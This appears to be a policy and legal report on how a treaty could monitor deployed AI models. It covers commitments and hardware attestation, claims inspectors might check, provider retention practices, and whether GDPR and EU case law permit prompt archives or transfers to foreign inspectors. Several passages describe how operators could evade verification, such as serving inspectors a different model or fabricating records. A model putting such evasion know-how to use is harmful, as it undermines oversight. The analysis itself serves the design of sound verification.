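# Privacy and secrecy of user prompts when deployed AI models are monitored under a treaty

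## What would treaty inspectors check in deployed models, and what do the records contain?

Researchers have proposed international agreements on the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and states have begun to consider them. Under such an agreement, each party would need a way to verify that the others follow the rules. Some of the checks would cover models already in service. These checks are difficult because the records that show which model answered a request usually also contain the request, which may be a medical history, a draft contract or an intelligence assessment. No treaty with inspections of this kind exists, so any account of one has to draw on existing law, arms control, research prototypes and how companies run their services today.

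A language model consists mainly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Inference means running the trained model to answer requests, without changing the weights. The prompt is everything that goes into a request: the user's text, any attached documents, and the instructions that the service's operator adds. The prover is the party whose computing is inspected, and the verifier is the party that checks it. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that some agreements would make each state both a prover and a verifier.

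These proposals rely heavily on two cryptographic tools, hashes and commitments. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it can be 64 characters long whether the file is a terabyte of weights or a one-line prompt. Changing one digit of the file changes the hash. Nobody can work back from the hash to the file, but anyone who guesses the file can confirm the guess by hashing it. This is a weakness for short texts, so a prover who wants to bind itself to a prompt without revealing it adds a long random number and hashes the two together. The result is a commitment. The prover gives the commitment to the verifier immediately and keeps the text and the random number. If the prover later reveals both, the verifier can recompute the hash to check whether the text was changed. A provider can also combine a day's commitments into one value and later reveal a single request for checking without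 revealing the others.

### Why a treaty on training might have to cover inference

Much of the thinking about AI treaties starts with training, because the size of a training run roughly indicates how capable and risky the model will be. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart (2024) use a cap on large training runs as one of their main examples. They add that states may later have to address inference as well.

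There are at least three ways to evade a rule that covers only training. A state can steal or copy the file containing a model's weights and run the model without having trained anything. A developer can submit one model for safety tests and serve another. A data centre's operator can describe training as inference. That description may be mostly true of reinforcement learning, a common late stage of training, because the model uses ordinary inference to produce many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the weights change only after that.

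*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by the American research institute RAND that had not gone through formal peer review, gives several reasons why inspectors should not rely only on testing the products that companies offer to the public. Such tests reveal nothing about a model that runs only inside a disinformation operation or a cyberattack unit. A dishonest operator might also recognise inspectors by their prompts or network addresses and give them a better-behaved model. The paper sets out six layers of verification that could each work alone: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors for physical quantities such as power, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The first three, which are technical, all need substantial research before they could withstand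 a determined state.

### Four claims that need different evidence

"Monitoring inference" can mean checking any of four claims, and they differ a great deal in what the verifier has to learn.

| Claim | Least information the verifier needs | Is the claim about content? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The declared model produced this output | A commitment to the declared weights, and trustworthy evidence that links the output to them | No, but rerunning a request takes the full prompt and output |
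| (b) The chips did inference, not training | Evidence about the type of work, such as how much data moves between groups of chips | No, but a tap on the chips' network can pick up text |
| (c) Declared work accounts for all computing | The number and location of chips, their hours in use, and the computing that each declared job took | No, though the length and time of requests may enter the sums |
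| (d) Nobody put the model to a forbidden use | The prompt and output, or a verdict on them from a method that both sides trust | Yes |

Claim (a) looks like the easiest place to begin. In May 2026 two AI safety organisations, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, brought together over 100 researchers and engineers to discuss verification. FAR.AI's summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), describes proof of which model version is running as technically tractable and commercially useful, since a company can also use it to guard against tampering by its own staff. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has publicly committed to a prototype that would sign outputs to tie them to particular weights. For a treaty, such proof is useful because it can show that the model in service is the one that passed the tests. Scher and Thiergart propose comparing a hash of the weights at evaluation with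 a hash at deployment, inside protected hardware. The hardware would issue an attestation, a signed report of what it had loaded.

For claim (b), the preferred method in the same paper is a physical restriction that needs no access to code or prompts. Chips that train a model together must exchange enormous amounts of data about how the weights should change, while the text of questions and answers is tiny by comparison. An inspector could therefore allow fast links within a group of, say, 128 chips, but only very slow links in and out of it. The group could still answer users efficiently but would be of little use in a training run spread over thousands of chips.

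The verifier can check claim (c) by comparing the chip-hours available with those used by declared jobs. Suppose, for illustration, that a data centre runs 10,000 chips for a month of 720 hours, which makes 7.2 million chip-hours. If the verifier has confirmed declared jobs worth 6.9 million, at most 300,000 remain for secret work. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of chips over multiple months. Even 2,000 chips for two months would use about 2.9 million chip-hours, so this data centre could not have hidden such a project in that month. This argument holds only if the declared jobs are real, which depends on claims (a) and (b). It also doesn't cover undeclared data centres. Inference records don't help with those, so inspectors would have to trace the chips themselves.

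Only claim (d) is about content itself. A ban on using a model to design weapons, for example, concerns what someone asked and what the model answered, so a person or program, perhaps software that screens prompts, has to examine both. According to Scher and Thiergart, any rule about how people use a model requires the verifier to know of every running copy and the agreed oversight to apply to each one. They think the most promising way to know of every copy is to keep the weights in a few closely watched data centres, with security good enough to stop the developer's own insiders from taking a copy out. That is a demanding requirement. Baker and colleagues add that most of their methods would miss a small deployment of a powerful model, and they concede that such a deployment could still be dangerous.

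If a treaty covered only the first three claims, inspectors would have no reason to read prompts, though the text might still pass through the inspection equipment. Baker and colleagues include prompts and outputs in the data that a prover would declare. They propose running the checks on machines that both sides have vetted and that release little more than a pass or a fail. Users' privacy would then depend on those machines.

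### What one request leaves behind

A lawyer might upload a client's contract to a legal research program and ask which clauses expose the client to liability. The program sends the request to a model provider through an API, an interface that lets one company's software call another's. OpenAI's published data terms for its API give a good idea of what can remain stored afterward.

1. The request arrives with an account, a time, a network address and a length. This is metadata, data about the request other than its text. OpenAI treats account details, usage statistics and billing information as "system data", and may store them outside the region that a customer has chosen for its content.

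2. The contract arrives too. If the program uses the separate file store, the contract stays there until the customer deletes it or an expiry date passes. Software also scans image and file inputs for child sexual abuse material.

3. The chips turn the text into long lists of intermediate numbers. To save work on a follow-up question, the provider may keep some of these, encrypted, on the same machine for up to 24 hours.

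4. Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and users see a summary of it or nothing. This hidden text can repeat whole passages of the contract. The answer depends on it, so anyone who wants to reproduce the answer has to have the reasoning or generate it again.

5. The model may call tools. It might run code in a temporary container, whose files disappear when the container expires, or send a query to an outside legal database. Whatever goes to an outside service falls under that service's own retention rules, so a client's name in a search query could survive on a server that neither the lawyer nor OpenAI controls.

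6. The answer goes back. Classifiers, programs that label text for signs of misuse, may add their verdicts, and these can join the prompt and the response in an abuse-monitoring log. The interface that OpenAI calls Responses also stores the response for at least 30 days unless the customer switches storage off.

The full inference record consists of the prompt, output, model version, time, account and technical settings. When the prompt includes a client's contract, the record can contain confidential information about both the client and the other party, even if neither has ever used an AI model.

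A treaty verifier would need some information that an abuse team has little use for. Repeating a request exactly, which is called recomputation, also requires any random seeds, the numerical precision and rounding rules, and sometimes the other requests that the chips processed in the same batch. Baker and colleagues include the batch because some models route a piece of text to different internal components depending on what else is in it. Checking the lawyer's request on such a model would also involve other users' prompts.

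### What providers keep in 2026

Business Standard's *AI firms sharpen privacy pitch as enterprises demand control over data* explains that a company that does not train on customers' data may still store it for debugging or abuse monitoring. OpenAI does not train on API data unless the customer opts in, but by default it keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. It keeps them longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. For business customers' use of ChatGPT, OpenAI keeps compliance logs for 30 days, and items deleted through its compliance interface can remain in internal storage for up to 30 more days.

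Under zero data retention, a provider does not store prompts and outputs after answering. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible API customers that it keeps no prompts or responses after processing and that its staff cannot review the content. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers a similar setting for the models it hosts. According to its *Data retention*, in the mode "none" AWS does not write requests or responses to durable storage or share them with the model's developer.

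OpenAI's zero-retention guarantee has limits that matter to anyone planning an inspection. Customers need OpenAI's approval, and the guarantee does not cover some functions, such as stored files. OpenAI always keeps images that a classifier flags as possible child abuse material for manual review. It also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for a particular model, after written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read flagged content. ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans do not include zero retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

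Anthropic, by contrast, began in June 2026 to require that prompts and outputs for its most capable models, the Mythos and Fable series, be stored for 30 days, even for organisations that previously had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies this by citing attacks that can be detected only across many requests, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. By default, no employee could read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open them through a controlled process, for instance after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access.

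Customers objected, and by November the company had softened the rule. Anthropic's *Covered Models* keeps the 30-day minimum as the default but gives eligible customers temporary access to zero retention while the company introduces a new system. Under that system, the customer stores the 30-day record with its own cloud provider and holds the encryption keys (Metz, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*). Anthropic's software scans the record from time to time. If it finds signs of an attack, it sends the customer the details and Anthropic an alert without the text. OpenAI has built a similar system, Private Safety Processing, which compares related requests held in storage that the customer controls. So "zero retention" with these safeguards increasingly means that only the customer keeps a copy. OpenAI is also testing a service that would hide prompts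 from the company even during processing.

All of these arrangements exist to catch misuse by customers, whereas a treaty inspector would be investigating the provider or the state behind it.

### When nobody has kept the record

Suppose the lawyer's firm has plain zero retention, so no copy of its prompts and answers exists anywhere, and inspectors come in March to check which model the provider was serving in January. The provider could fabricate "January" records by running the approved model on invented prompts the week before the visit. Those records would pass a rerun because the approved model did produce them. The inspectors would learn only that the provider has the approved model.

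If the provider sends the verifier a hash of each record when the model answers, the verifier can detect records invented later because they will not match the hashes. The provider could still send the hash of a false record that names the approved model when another model answered, but rerunning that record would probably expose the mismatch. If the provider left out enough requests, the verifier would see chip-hours that no declared job explains.

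But the commitment does not preserve the text, so once the last copy is deleted, nobody can show what text the hash was made from. The hash then proves only that some record once existed. Inspectors therefore have to check the record before it is deleted, or someone has to keep it until they do.

Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to keep less data. The verifier could pick hashes at random, without seeing any text, and the provider would store only the matching records. Storage could last a few days, in encrypted form, in the customer's own country. Large customers could keep their own logs and submit them on request, and small ones could be exempt and vouch for their own data. Each of these options reduces assurance. A provider that learns which requests were selected while it is still answering them might treat them differently, and a small customer may well not notice that a somewhat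 smaller model has replaced the declared one. Baker and colleagues roughly calculate that storage would add on the order of 0.01% to the cost of inference. They worry more about leaks, data protection rules and what customers want.

Logs held by the customer fit best with what Anthropic and OpenAI now offer, and they seem to me the least intrusive of these options for an ordinary law firm.

 

They work less well where the customer is a ministry of the inspected state, because the ministry then holds the evidence and has a motive to alter it. An early commitment would let inspectors detect an altered log but not recover a lost one. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make refusing to cooperate a violation in its own right, and that nuclear non-proliferation practice already treats refusal as a sign of a worse violation.

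## What would European data protection law require of a monitoring treaty?

A provider in the European Union that keeps inference records has to follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Suppose a treaty requires a provider in France to keep all its inference records for 30 days and show inspectors a random sample, so they can check which model answered. Assume the inspectors work for a French authority, because a foreign or international inspectorate would also have to satisfy the rules on transferring data abroad. One sampled record comes from a woman who pasted in her brother's hospital discharge letter and asked whether his new epilepsy drug might explain his mood.

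### Are prompts personal data?

Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The woman's account identifies her, and the letter names her brother and probably his doctor. The record therefore probably holds personal data on three people, two of whom may never have dealt with the provider. Removing her account number would not protect the other two, because the letter would still name them.

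The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, takes the same view in general terms. Its *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026) list prompts, uploaded documents and usage logs among the personal data that language models may process, and note that such data often link directly to identifiable users. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) adds voice recordings and stored "memories" to the list, and cites research in which people confided intimate matters to chatbots at least as readily as to other people.

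Some prompts, such as an anonymous request to sort a list of numbers, contain no personal data. But the provider can't tell which ones without examining them, so in practice it would have to treat the whole archive as personal data.

Article 9 is stricter about "special categories" of data, which include health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and trade union membership. It forbids processing them unless an exception applies. The EU's Court of Justice reads the categories broadly. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, it treated the name of an official's partner as data on sexual orientation because readers could infer the official's orientation from it. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, it held that a single sensitive item can bring a whole dataset under the prohibition if the collector gathers the data together and cannot separate the items. A sample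 of a few thousand conversations would almost certainly contain such an item.

The woman could consent to the use of her own data, but not her brother's. A treaty would probably have to rely on the exception for substantial public interest in Article 9(2)(g), which requires a law that is proportionate, respects the essence of the right to data protection and contains specific safeguards for the people concerned.

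### Which legal basis could a treaty use?

Every use of personal data also needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. Consent would work poorly, because users who refused would drop out of the sample, and a dishonest provider could serve its undeclared model only to those users. Two other bases look more suitable. The provider could rely on Article 6(1)(c), which covers processing necessary to comply with a legal obligation. The inspectors could rely on Article 6(1)(e), which covers tasks in the public interest and the exercise of official authority.

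Under Article 6(3) of the GDPR, the legal obligation or public task that justifies the processing must come from EU law or the law of a member state, and that law must pursue a public interest and be proportionate to it. A treaty that the EU concludes becomes part of EU law, but from a clause such as "parties shall cooperate with inspections", a provider could not tell which records to keep and users could not tell who might read them. The EU or France would need to pass a detailed implementing law.

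The choice between the two legal bases affects users' rights, because people can object to processing under Article 6(1)(e) but not under Article 6(1)(c). The woman could not object to the provider storing her record, or have it deleted while the legal duty lasted. She could object to the inspectors using it, and they would then have to show compelling grounds to continue.

When a business such as a law firm uses a model, the firm is usually the "controller", which decides why and how to process the data, and the provider is its "processor", which acts on the firm's instructions. Article 28 of the GDPR lets EU or national law override those instructions, so a statute could require storage even where the provider has promised zero data retention in its contract. The implementing law would have to name the controller of the treaty archive, since otherwise the firm and the provider could each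 refer a complaining client to the other.

The Court has repeatedly held that processing is not "necessary" if a less intrusive method would reasonably achieve the aim just as effectively. An obligation to keep text might therefore be lawful when the treaty enters into force but become hard to defend a few years later, if engineers build a check that works as well without the text.

### What would the implementing law have to contain?

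Article 5 of the GDPR limits processing to the data that the purpose requires, a principle called data minimisation. A law that gave inspectors users' text only to distinguish inference from training, or to account for all computing, would therefore probably breach this principle. Rerunning requests does require their text, but only for the requests in the sample.

If a provider answers 100 million requests a day and inspectors check 1,000 of them, storing everything for 30 days means keeping 3 billion records in order to check 30,000. A sample this small can still reveal an undeclared model. If such a model handled 1% of requests, and the check reliably recognised its outputs, the chance that 300 random checks would all miss it is about 5% (0.99^300). With 1,000 checks, the chance falls below one in 20,000. A regulator could reasonably ask why the provider should keep the other records after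 the inspectors have drawn the day's sample.

Under the principle of storage limitation, keeping data for thirty days is defensible only if selecting and checking the sample takes that long. If inspectors chose their sample within a day, they could let the provider delete the rest the next morning.

Purpose limitation is harder to secure. Users wrote their prompts to get an answer, so verification is a new purpose, which Article 6(4) allows if a necessary and proportionate law provides for it. Preventing further reuse is more difficult. An inspector checking model identity might come across a confession to tax fraud, and police, immigration officials and private litigants could all find uses for the archived prompts. The law would have to forbid these uses, or at least define narrow exceptions in advance.

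Users would also have to know about the inspections. Christakis found that all five chatbot services he studied reserve the right to have people read conversations, but only Google's Gemini warns users in the interface not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. The Council of Europe's draft calls for more than formal privacy notices, including explanations that people can understand while using the system. The brother is a harder case because his data came from someone else. Article 14 gives people in his position a right to information, with exceptions where informing them would take disproportionate effort or where a law expressly provides for obtaining the data and protects their interests.

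Article 23 lets legislators restrict some of these rights to protect national security, defence, public security or other important public interests, and for inspections connected with those aims. A treaty might need this power to stop a provider from telling users, before a check is over, which conversations the inspectors selected, or to stop people from using the right to object to remove their conversations from a random sample. The law that restricts the rights must specify the purposes, the types of data, the storage periods and the safeguards against abuse. The need for a legal basis, the prohibition in Article 9 and the duty to assess risks would still apply.

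Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk, such as the large-scale use of health data. Legislators can carry out the assessment once, when they draft the law, so that each provider doesn't have to. They must also consult the data protection authority. The Council of Europe's draft says that an assessment does not by itself make processing legitimate and may lead to the conclusion that the processing should not begin. Where a trade-off creates a significant risk to people's rights, the draft gives priority to those rights. It also says that monitoring AI companions for safety requires access to users' conversations, which undermines their expectations of privacy.

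The draft is not binding, and it interprets a different treaty, the Council of Europe's data protection convention (Convention 108). Simmons & Simmons' *Council of Europe draft LLM guidelines* (2026) still treats the draft as a useful guide to what regulators under GDPR-style laws may expect, because the underlying principles are the same. According to PPC Land's *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents*, the committee's timetable pointed towards adoption at its November 2026 plenary.

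### Does an inspector who holds only commitments hold personal data?

Most of these duties would not apply to the inspectors if the data they held were not personal. The leading case on this point arose from the 2017 resolution of Banco Popular, a failed Spanish bank. After the resolution, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, with codes instead of names. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees data protection in EU institutions, that the SRB had not told them about sharing comments with Deloitte.

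The Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the ruling, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), sets out three findings. Personal opinions relate to the people who express them, without any further analysis of content or purpose, because they express a person's thinking. Pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient if the coding effectively prevents that recipient from identifying anyone. But the duty to inform people depends on the controller's position when it collects the data, so the SRB should have mentioned Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

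The Court decided the case under the regulation for EU institutions, not the GDPR. Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that both laws define "personal data" and "pseudonymisation" identically, so the reasoning also applies under the GDPR.

Suppose the French inspectors hold only commitments, while the provider keeps the random numbers used to make them. A commitment on its own identifies nobody, so it would probably not be personal data in the inspectors' hands. The provider holds the records, so it would still be handling personal data and would have to tell its users about the inspectorate. A plain hash of a short, guessable prompt would be riskier, and a commitment that arrives with an account number or an exact time could also identify someone.

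The position is less certain if inspectors have the power to open commitments. In *Breyer* (2016), a website operator logged its visitors' changing network addresses. It could not name the visitors, but after a cyberattack it could ask the authorities to obtain their names from the internet provider. The Court held that this legal route could make the addresses personal data for the operator. By analogy, if a treaty lets inspectors demand the text behind any commitment, one could argue that every commitment is personal data for them from the start. The argument is much weaker if the law allows a sampled record to be opened only inside a sealed machine that returns a pass or a fail, because the inspectors then have no lawful way to identify the person.

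### Would the Digital Omnibus change the definition?

The EU is revising the GDPR through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal, as quoted by the National Law Review, would have changed the definition of personal data so that information is not personal for an entity that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if someone else can. The EU's data protection authorities supported simplification but opposed this change, according to GRC Report's *EU Data Watchdogs Back Digital Omnibus Simplification*. A February 2026 draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, removed the change, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*.

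The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) says the text keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds an Article 25a on when pseudonymised data are personal. The law firm reads the new article as reflecting the SRB ruling: data can be personal for a controller and its processors, but not for an independent recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone.

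The privacy organisation noyb reads the same text as a real narrowing of the GDPR's scope. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports noyb's view that user IDs and network addresses would regularly fall outside the GDPR, and that companies would largely decide for themselves whether their data count as personal. The two readings lead to the same result for an inspector who holds properly made commitments, but they differ more for an inspectorate that receives metadata such as account codes, which would often fall outside the GDPR under noyb's reading.

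Passing on pseudonymised data creates a further problem when they go to a third party who can identify the people concerned. An earlier compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) added a paragraph on this case. It could arise if an inspectorate shared timed records with an intelligence service, which might match them with its own intercepts.

The Council also wants to make it easier to process personal data for AI. According to noyb, companies that use or train AI would benefit from a presumption that their legitimate interests prevail. This might help a provider that kept records voluntarily, but it would not help the inspectors, because public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests when they perform their tasks. None of this is law yet. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), published on 24 November, notes that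 negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament has adopted its position.

### Could a government invoke national security?

A government might answer that a treaty on dangerous AI concerns national security, which Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves to each member state. The GDPR does not apply to activities outside the scope of EU law. If a French intelligence service runs its own model on its own computers and keeps its own records, this argument probably succeeds.

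The argument that national security puts monitoring outside EU law is unlikely to succeed for a duty placed on a private company. In *Privacy International*, decided on 6 October 2020, the Court of Justice considered British rules under which telecoms companies passed bulk data on communications to the intelligence agencies. The United Kingdom argued that this was a matter of national security and therefore outside EU law. The Court disagreed because the companies had to process the data, and EU law governs how they do so. It applied the same reasoning to French and Belgian laws in *La Quadrature du Net*, decided the same day. It also said that measures a state carries out directly, without requiring providers to process data, fall mainly under national law.

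The inspectorate might not qualify for the exception either. In January 2024 the Court held that the GDPR applied to an Austrian parliamentary committee investigating a domestic intelligence agency, because overseeing a security body is not in itself a national security activity. By the same logic, a civilian authority that checks whether companies comply with an AI treaty could hardly claim the exception merely because the treaty serves security.

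National security can still justify more intrusive measures under EU law. *La Quadrature du Net* allows a state to order general retention of communications data when it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. The order must be limited in time and open to review by a court or an independent body. The state may renew it if the threat persists, but it can't make retention systematic. A monitoring treaty is meant to operate every day for years, so this exception would suit a crisis better than routine verification.

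### How far do the rulings on telecoms data apply?

In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies store data on nearly everyone's communications. It objected that the directive covered people with no link to crime, made no exception for professional secrecy, set no objective limits on access to the data, and did not require a court or independent body to review access beforehand.

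| | The 2006 data retention directive | The hypothetical treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What companies store | Who contacted whom, when and from where, but no content | Full prompts, documents and answers |
| Whose data | Practically everyone with a phone or internet connection | Everyone who uses the covered models, and people they mention |
| For how long | Between six months and two years | Up to 30 days |
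| Whom the authorities investigate | Users suspected of serious crime | The provider |
| What the authorities receive | Any stored data that national law lets them request | A random sample |

The treaty would be more intrusive than the directive because it covers content. The directive gave no access to what people had said or written, which is one reason the Court did not find that it destroyed the "essence" of the right to private life. In *Schrems* (2015), the Court held that generalised access by public authorities to the content of electronic communications does compromise that essence. EU law does not allow governments to balance such an interference against a public interest, however important.

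Other differences between telecoms retention and treaty monitoring favour the treaty. Telecoms retention records each person's contacts and movements so that investigators can later examine anyone. A treaty inspector is checking the machine and has no reason to look up a particular user. The subject of a prompt doesn't affect its usefulness for the check. A law could even forbid searching the records by name.

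The telecoms cases also rest mainly on the ePrivacy Directive, a separate law on the confidentiality of communications between people. That directive may not cover conversations with a chatbot, which have only one human participant. The case law would still constrain a treaty, though. In *La Quadrature du Net* the Court also held, under Article 23 of the GDPR, that states may not require hosting services to retain personal data generally and indiscriminately. A provider that stores users' chats and files looks rather like a hosting service.

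The Court has since allowed some retention of data that reveals little about people. In April 2024, in a French case on online copyright infringement, it accepted general storage of IP addresses, provided that different sets of data were kept strictly separate, so that no one could draw precise conclusions about a person's private life. That reasoning could support an archive of commitments with separately encrypted text and a short deadline for deletion, but not an archive of readable conversations.

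### What happened when a court ordered OpenAI to keep its logs?

A copyright case in the United States provides an example of compulsory retention. The New York Times and other publishers, who are suing OpenAI in a federal court in New York, argued that chat logs might show ChatGPT reproducing their articles. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to delete or that privacy laws might require it to delete.

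OpenAI said publicly in June 2025 that the order affected ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and API customers without a zero-retention agreement, but not the Enterprise and Edu plans. OpenAI put the data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

The order as issued in May contained no exception for Europeans. In the same statement, OpenAI responded to the question of whether it was breaching the GDPR by saying that it was complying with the order because it had to follow the law, and that it was challenging the order. An American court order does not create a legal obligation under Article 6(1)(c), because Article 6(3) recognises only EU and member state law. OpenAI would therefore have needed another legal basis for European users, most plausibly its own legitimate interest in obeying the court.

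The duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the parties that the judge approved in October. OpenAI returned to its normal deletion periods but kept some of the data it had stored between April and September.

By then the parties were disputing a different set of records. The publishers had first sought 120 million conversations and settled for a random sample of 20 million, which OpenAI said dated from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations. It argued publicly that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample after removing identifying details, and in January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision. He considered users sufficiently protected by the reduction from tens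 of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting the lawyers' use of the material.

The treaty's drafters would face a similar problem. Once a provider has to keep records for inspectors, anyone else with the legal power to demand those records can do so. An EU law could forbid other uses within the EU, but it would not bind an American judge dealing with an American company. The surest protection is to delete the text soon after the check. The dispute over the sample also shows that a random sample can quickly become large if nobody fixes its size in advance.

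### Would a well-drafted treaty be lawful?

The best case for a treaty starts from existing EU law, which already lets public authorities inspect personal data to supervise companies, as data protection authorities can under the GDPR. The EU's AI Act also requires the logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, though these logs record events and need not contain whole conversations. Preventing the uncontrolled spread of dangerous AI systems is at least as important as the public interests the Court has accepted in other cases. The implementing law could limit inspectors to a few hundred random records a day, check them in a sealed machine, forbid any search by name and require deletion within days. It could exempt lawyers and doctors, or let them hold their own logs. The authorities would then learn nothing about the woman or her brother except that the declared model had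 answered one request.

The best case against it is that storing the text is already an interference, before any inspector looks at it, as the Court has consistently held in the retention cases. The provider would have to keep text from all its users, including the most private things many people write, although almost none of these users has any connection with a violation. Users who know this may stop asking about an illness or a political plan, which also affects freedom of expression. A sealed machine protects people only while it works and the law stays the same. A later government could order the provider to keep the text for longer or open it to the police, and the hardware and the legal duty to store would already be in place.

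The outcome would probably depend on how much readable text the law made providers keep. A treaty that required commitments for every request but text for only a small sample would have good prospects, especially if no person read the sample. A treaty that required a 30-day archive of every conversation would be vulnerable even if inspectors opened very little of it. Giving inspectors general access to that archive would probably breach the essence of the right to private life. A ban on certain uses of a model would be the hardest rule to reconcile with the case law, because enforcing it means examining what users wrote.

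The EU's Court of Justice could review a monitoring treaty before the EU joined it, without waiting for a user to sue. Under Article 218(11) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a member state, the European Parliament, the Council or the Commission can ask the Court whether a planned international agreement is compatible with the EU treaties. In 2017 the Court used this procedure to stop a draft agreement with Canada on air passengers' data, and listed the changes the negotiators would have to make.

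## Could prompt records lawfully go to a foreign or international inspectorate?

States that distrust one another are unlikely to accept a treaty under which each inspects only its own companies, so the inspectors would probably come from another party or from an international organisation that the parties had set up. If the French provider gave them the record about the woman's brother and his epilepsy drug, it would also have to comply with Chapter V of the GDPR, which governs transfers of personal data to countries outside the EU and to international organisations.

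### The rules on transfers

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, explains in *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) that every transfer needs both a legal basis under Article 6, like any other use of personal data, and a separate ground in Chapter V. A demand from a foreign authority is not itself a legal basis or a ground for transfer.

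Under Article 45, the European Commission can decide that a country's protection of personal data is adequate, meaning essentially equivalent to the EU's. In *Schrems II* (2020), the Court of Justice struck down the Commission's decision on the United States, partly because Europeans had no effective remedy against surveillance by American agencies. An adequacy decision may cover only some recipients, so the EDPB wants its scope checked case by case. Anyone sending prompts to an American inspectorate under the present EU–US data framework would have to show that the framework covers such a body and not only companies.

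Without an adequacy decision, Article 46 allows a transfer with appropriate safeguards, for example in a binding instrument between public authorities. The EDPB thinks a treaty can provide these safeguards even where a private company sends data directly to a foreign authority. It knows of few such treaties, and the one it cites, a protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime, was not in force in June 2025. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is stricter. In *Transfers of Personal Data to Third Countries or International Organisations*, it says that a binding instrument is not an appropriate safeguard if either the sender or the recipient is a private body. A treaty could avoid this dispute by having the provider give its sample to a French authority, which would then pass it on.

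Article 49 contains exceptions for specific situations, including important reasons of public interest. The EDPB interprets them narrowly and says they mainly concern occasional, non-repetitive processing. A single inspection after a whistleblower's report might qualify, but daily sampling of prompts would not.

Under Article 48, a foreign authority's order to disclose data has no force in the EU unless it is based on an international agreement. The article's wording covers only orders from third countries, not those from international organisations, though the rest of Chapter V still applies to the latter. The agreement would also need to let inspectors approach companies directly. If an agreement provides only for cooperation between governments, the EDPB says that companies should generally refer the foreign authority to their own national authority.

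A provider could hardly avoid the need for a treaty by keeping logs voluntarily. According to the EDPB, a company cannot rely on its legitimate interests to store data in advance for law enforcement if the storage is unrelated to its own business. The same would probably apply to an archive kept for foreign inspectors.

### Who could enforce users' rights?

Under Article 46 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016), safeguards are enough to permit a transfer only if people have enforceable rights and effective legal remedies. This condition is hard to meet if the treaty gives the inspectorate immunity from lawsuits in national courts. The parties might have good reason to grant that immunity, because a state hiding a model could otherwise use its own judges to obstruct an inspection.

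Suppose an inspector copies the hospital letter and the copy reaches the brother's employer. If the inspectorate is immune, the brother cannot sue it in Paris. He could sue the provider, but the provider may have done what the treaty required.

The treaty could set up an independent tribunal with power to order deletion and award compensation. It could also make the host state pay compensation and recover the money from the inspectorate, or waive the inspectorate's immunity for data protection claims. Each option has drawbacks. A tribunal hearing the brother's case might have to examine how the inspectors chose his record, which they would prefer to keep secret, and a waiver would expose the inspectorate to obstruction again. But without a remedy like these, the transfer would probably fail under Article 46, however carefully the inspectors handled the data.

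### The agreement with Canada on air passengers

In June 2014 the EU and Canada signed an agreement under which airlines would send a Canadian authority the booking record of every passenger flying between them. The authority would screen the records automatically for signs of terrorism or serious transnational crime and could keep them for five years. The European Parliament, whose consent the agreement needed, asked the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) whether it was lawful. The Court answered in *Opinion 1/15* (2017), which its press release described as its first ruling on whether a draft international agreement was compatible with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. In *Data Protection, Data Transfers, and International Agreements*, Kuner (2017) considered it the Court's most significant ruling on the international side of data protection since *Schrems* in 2015.

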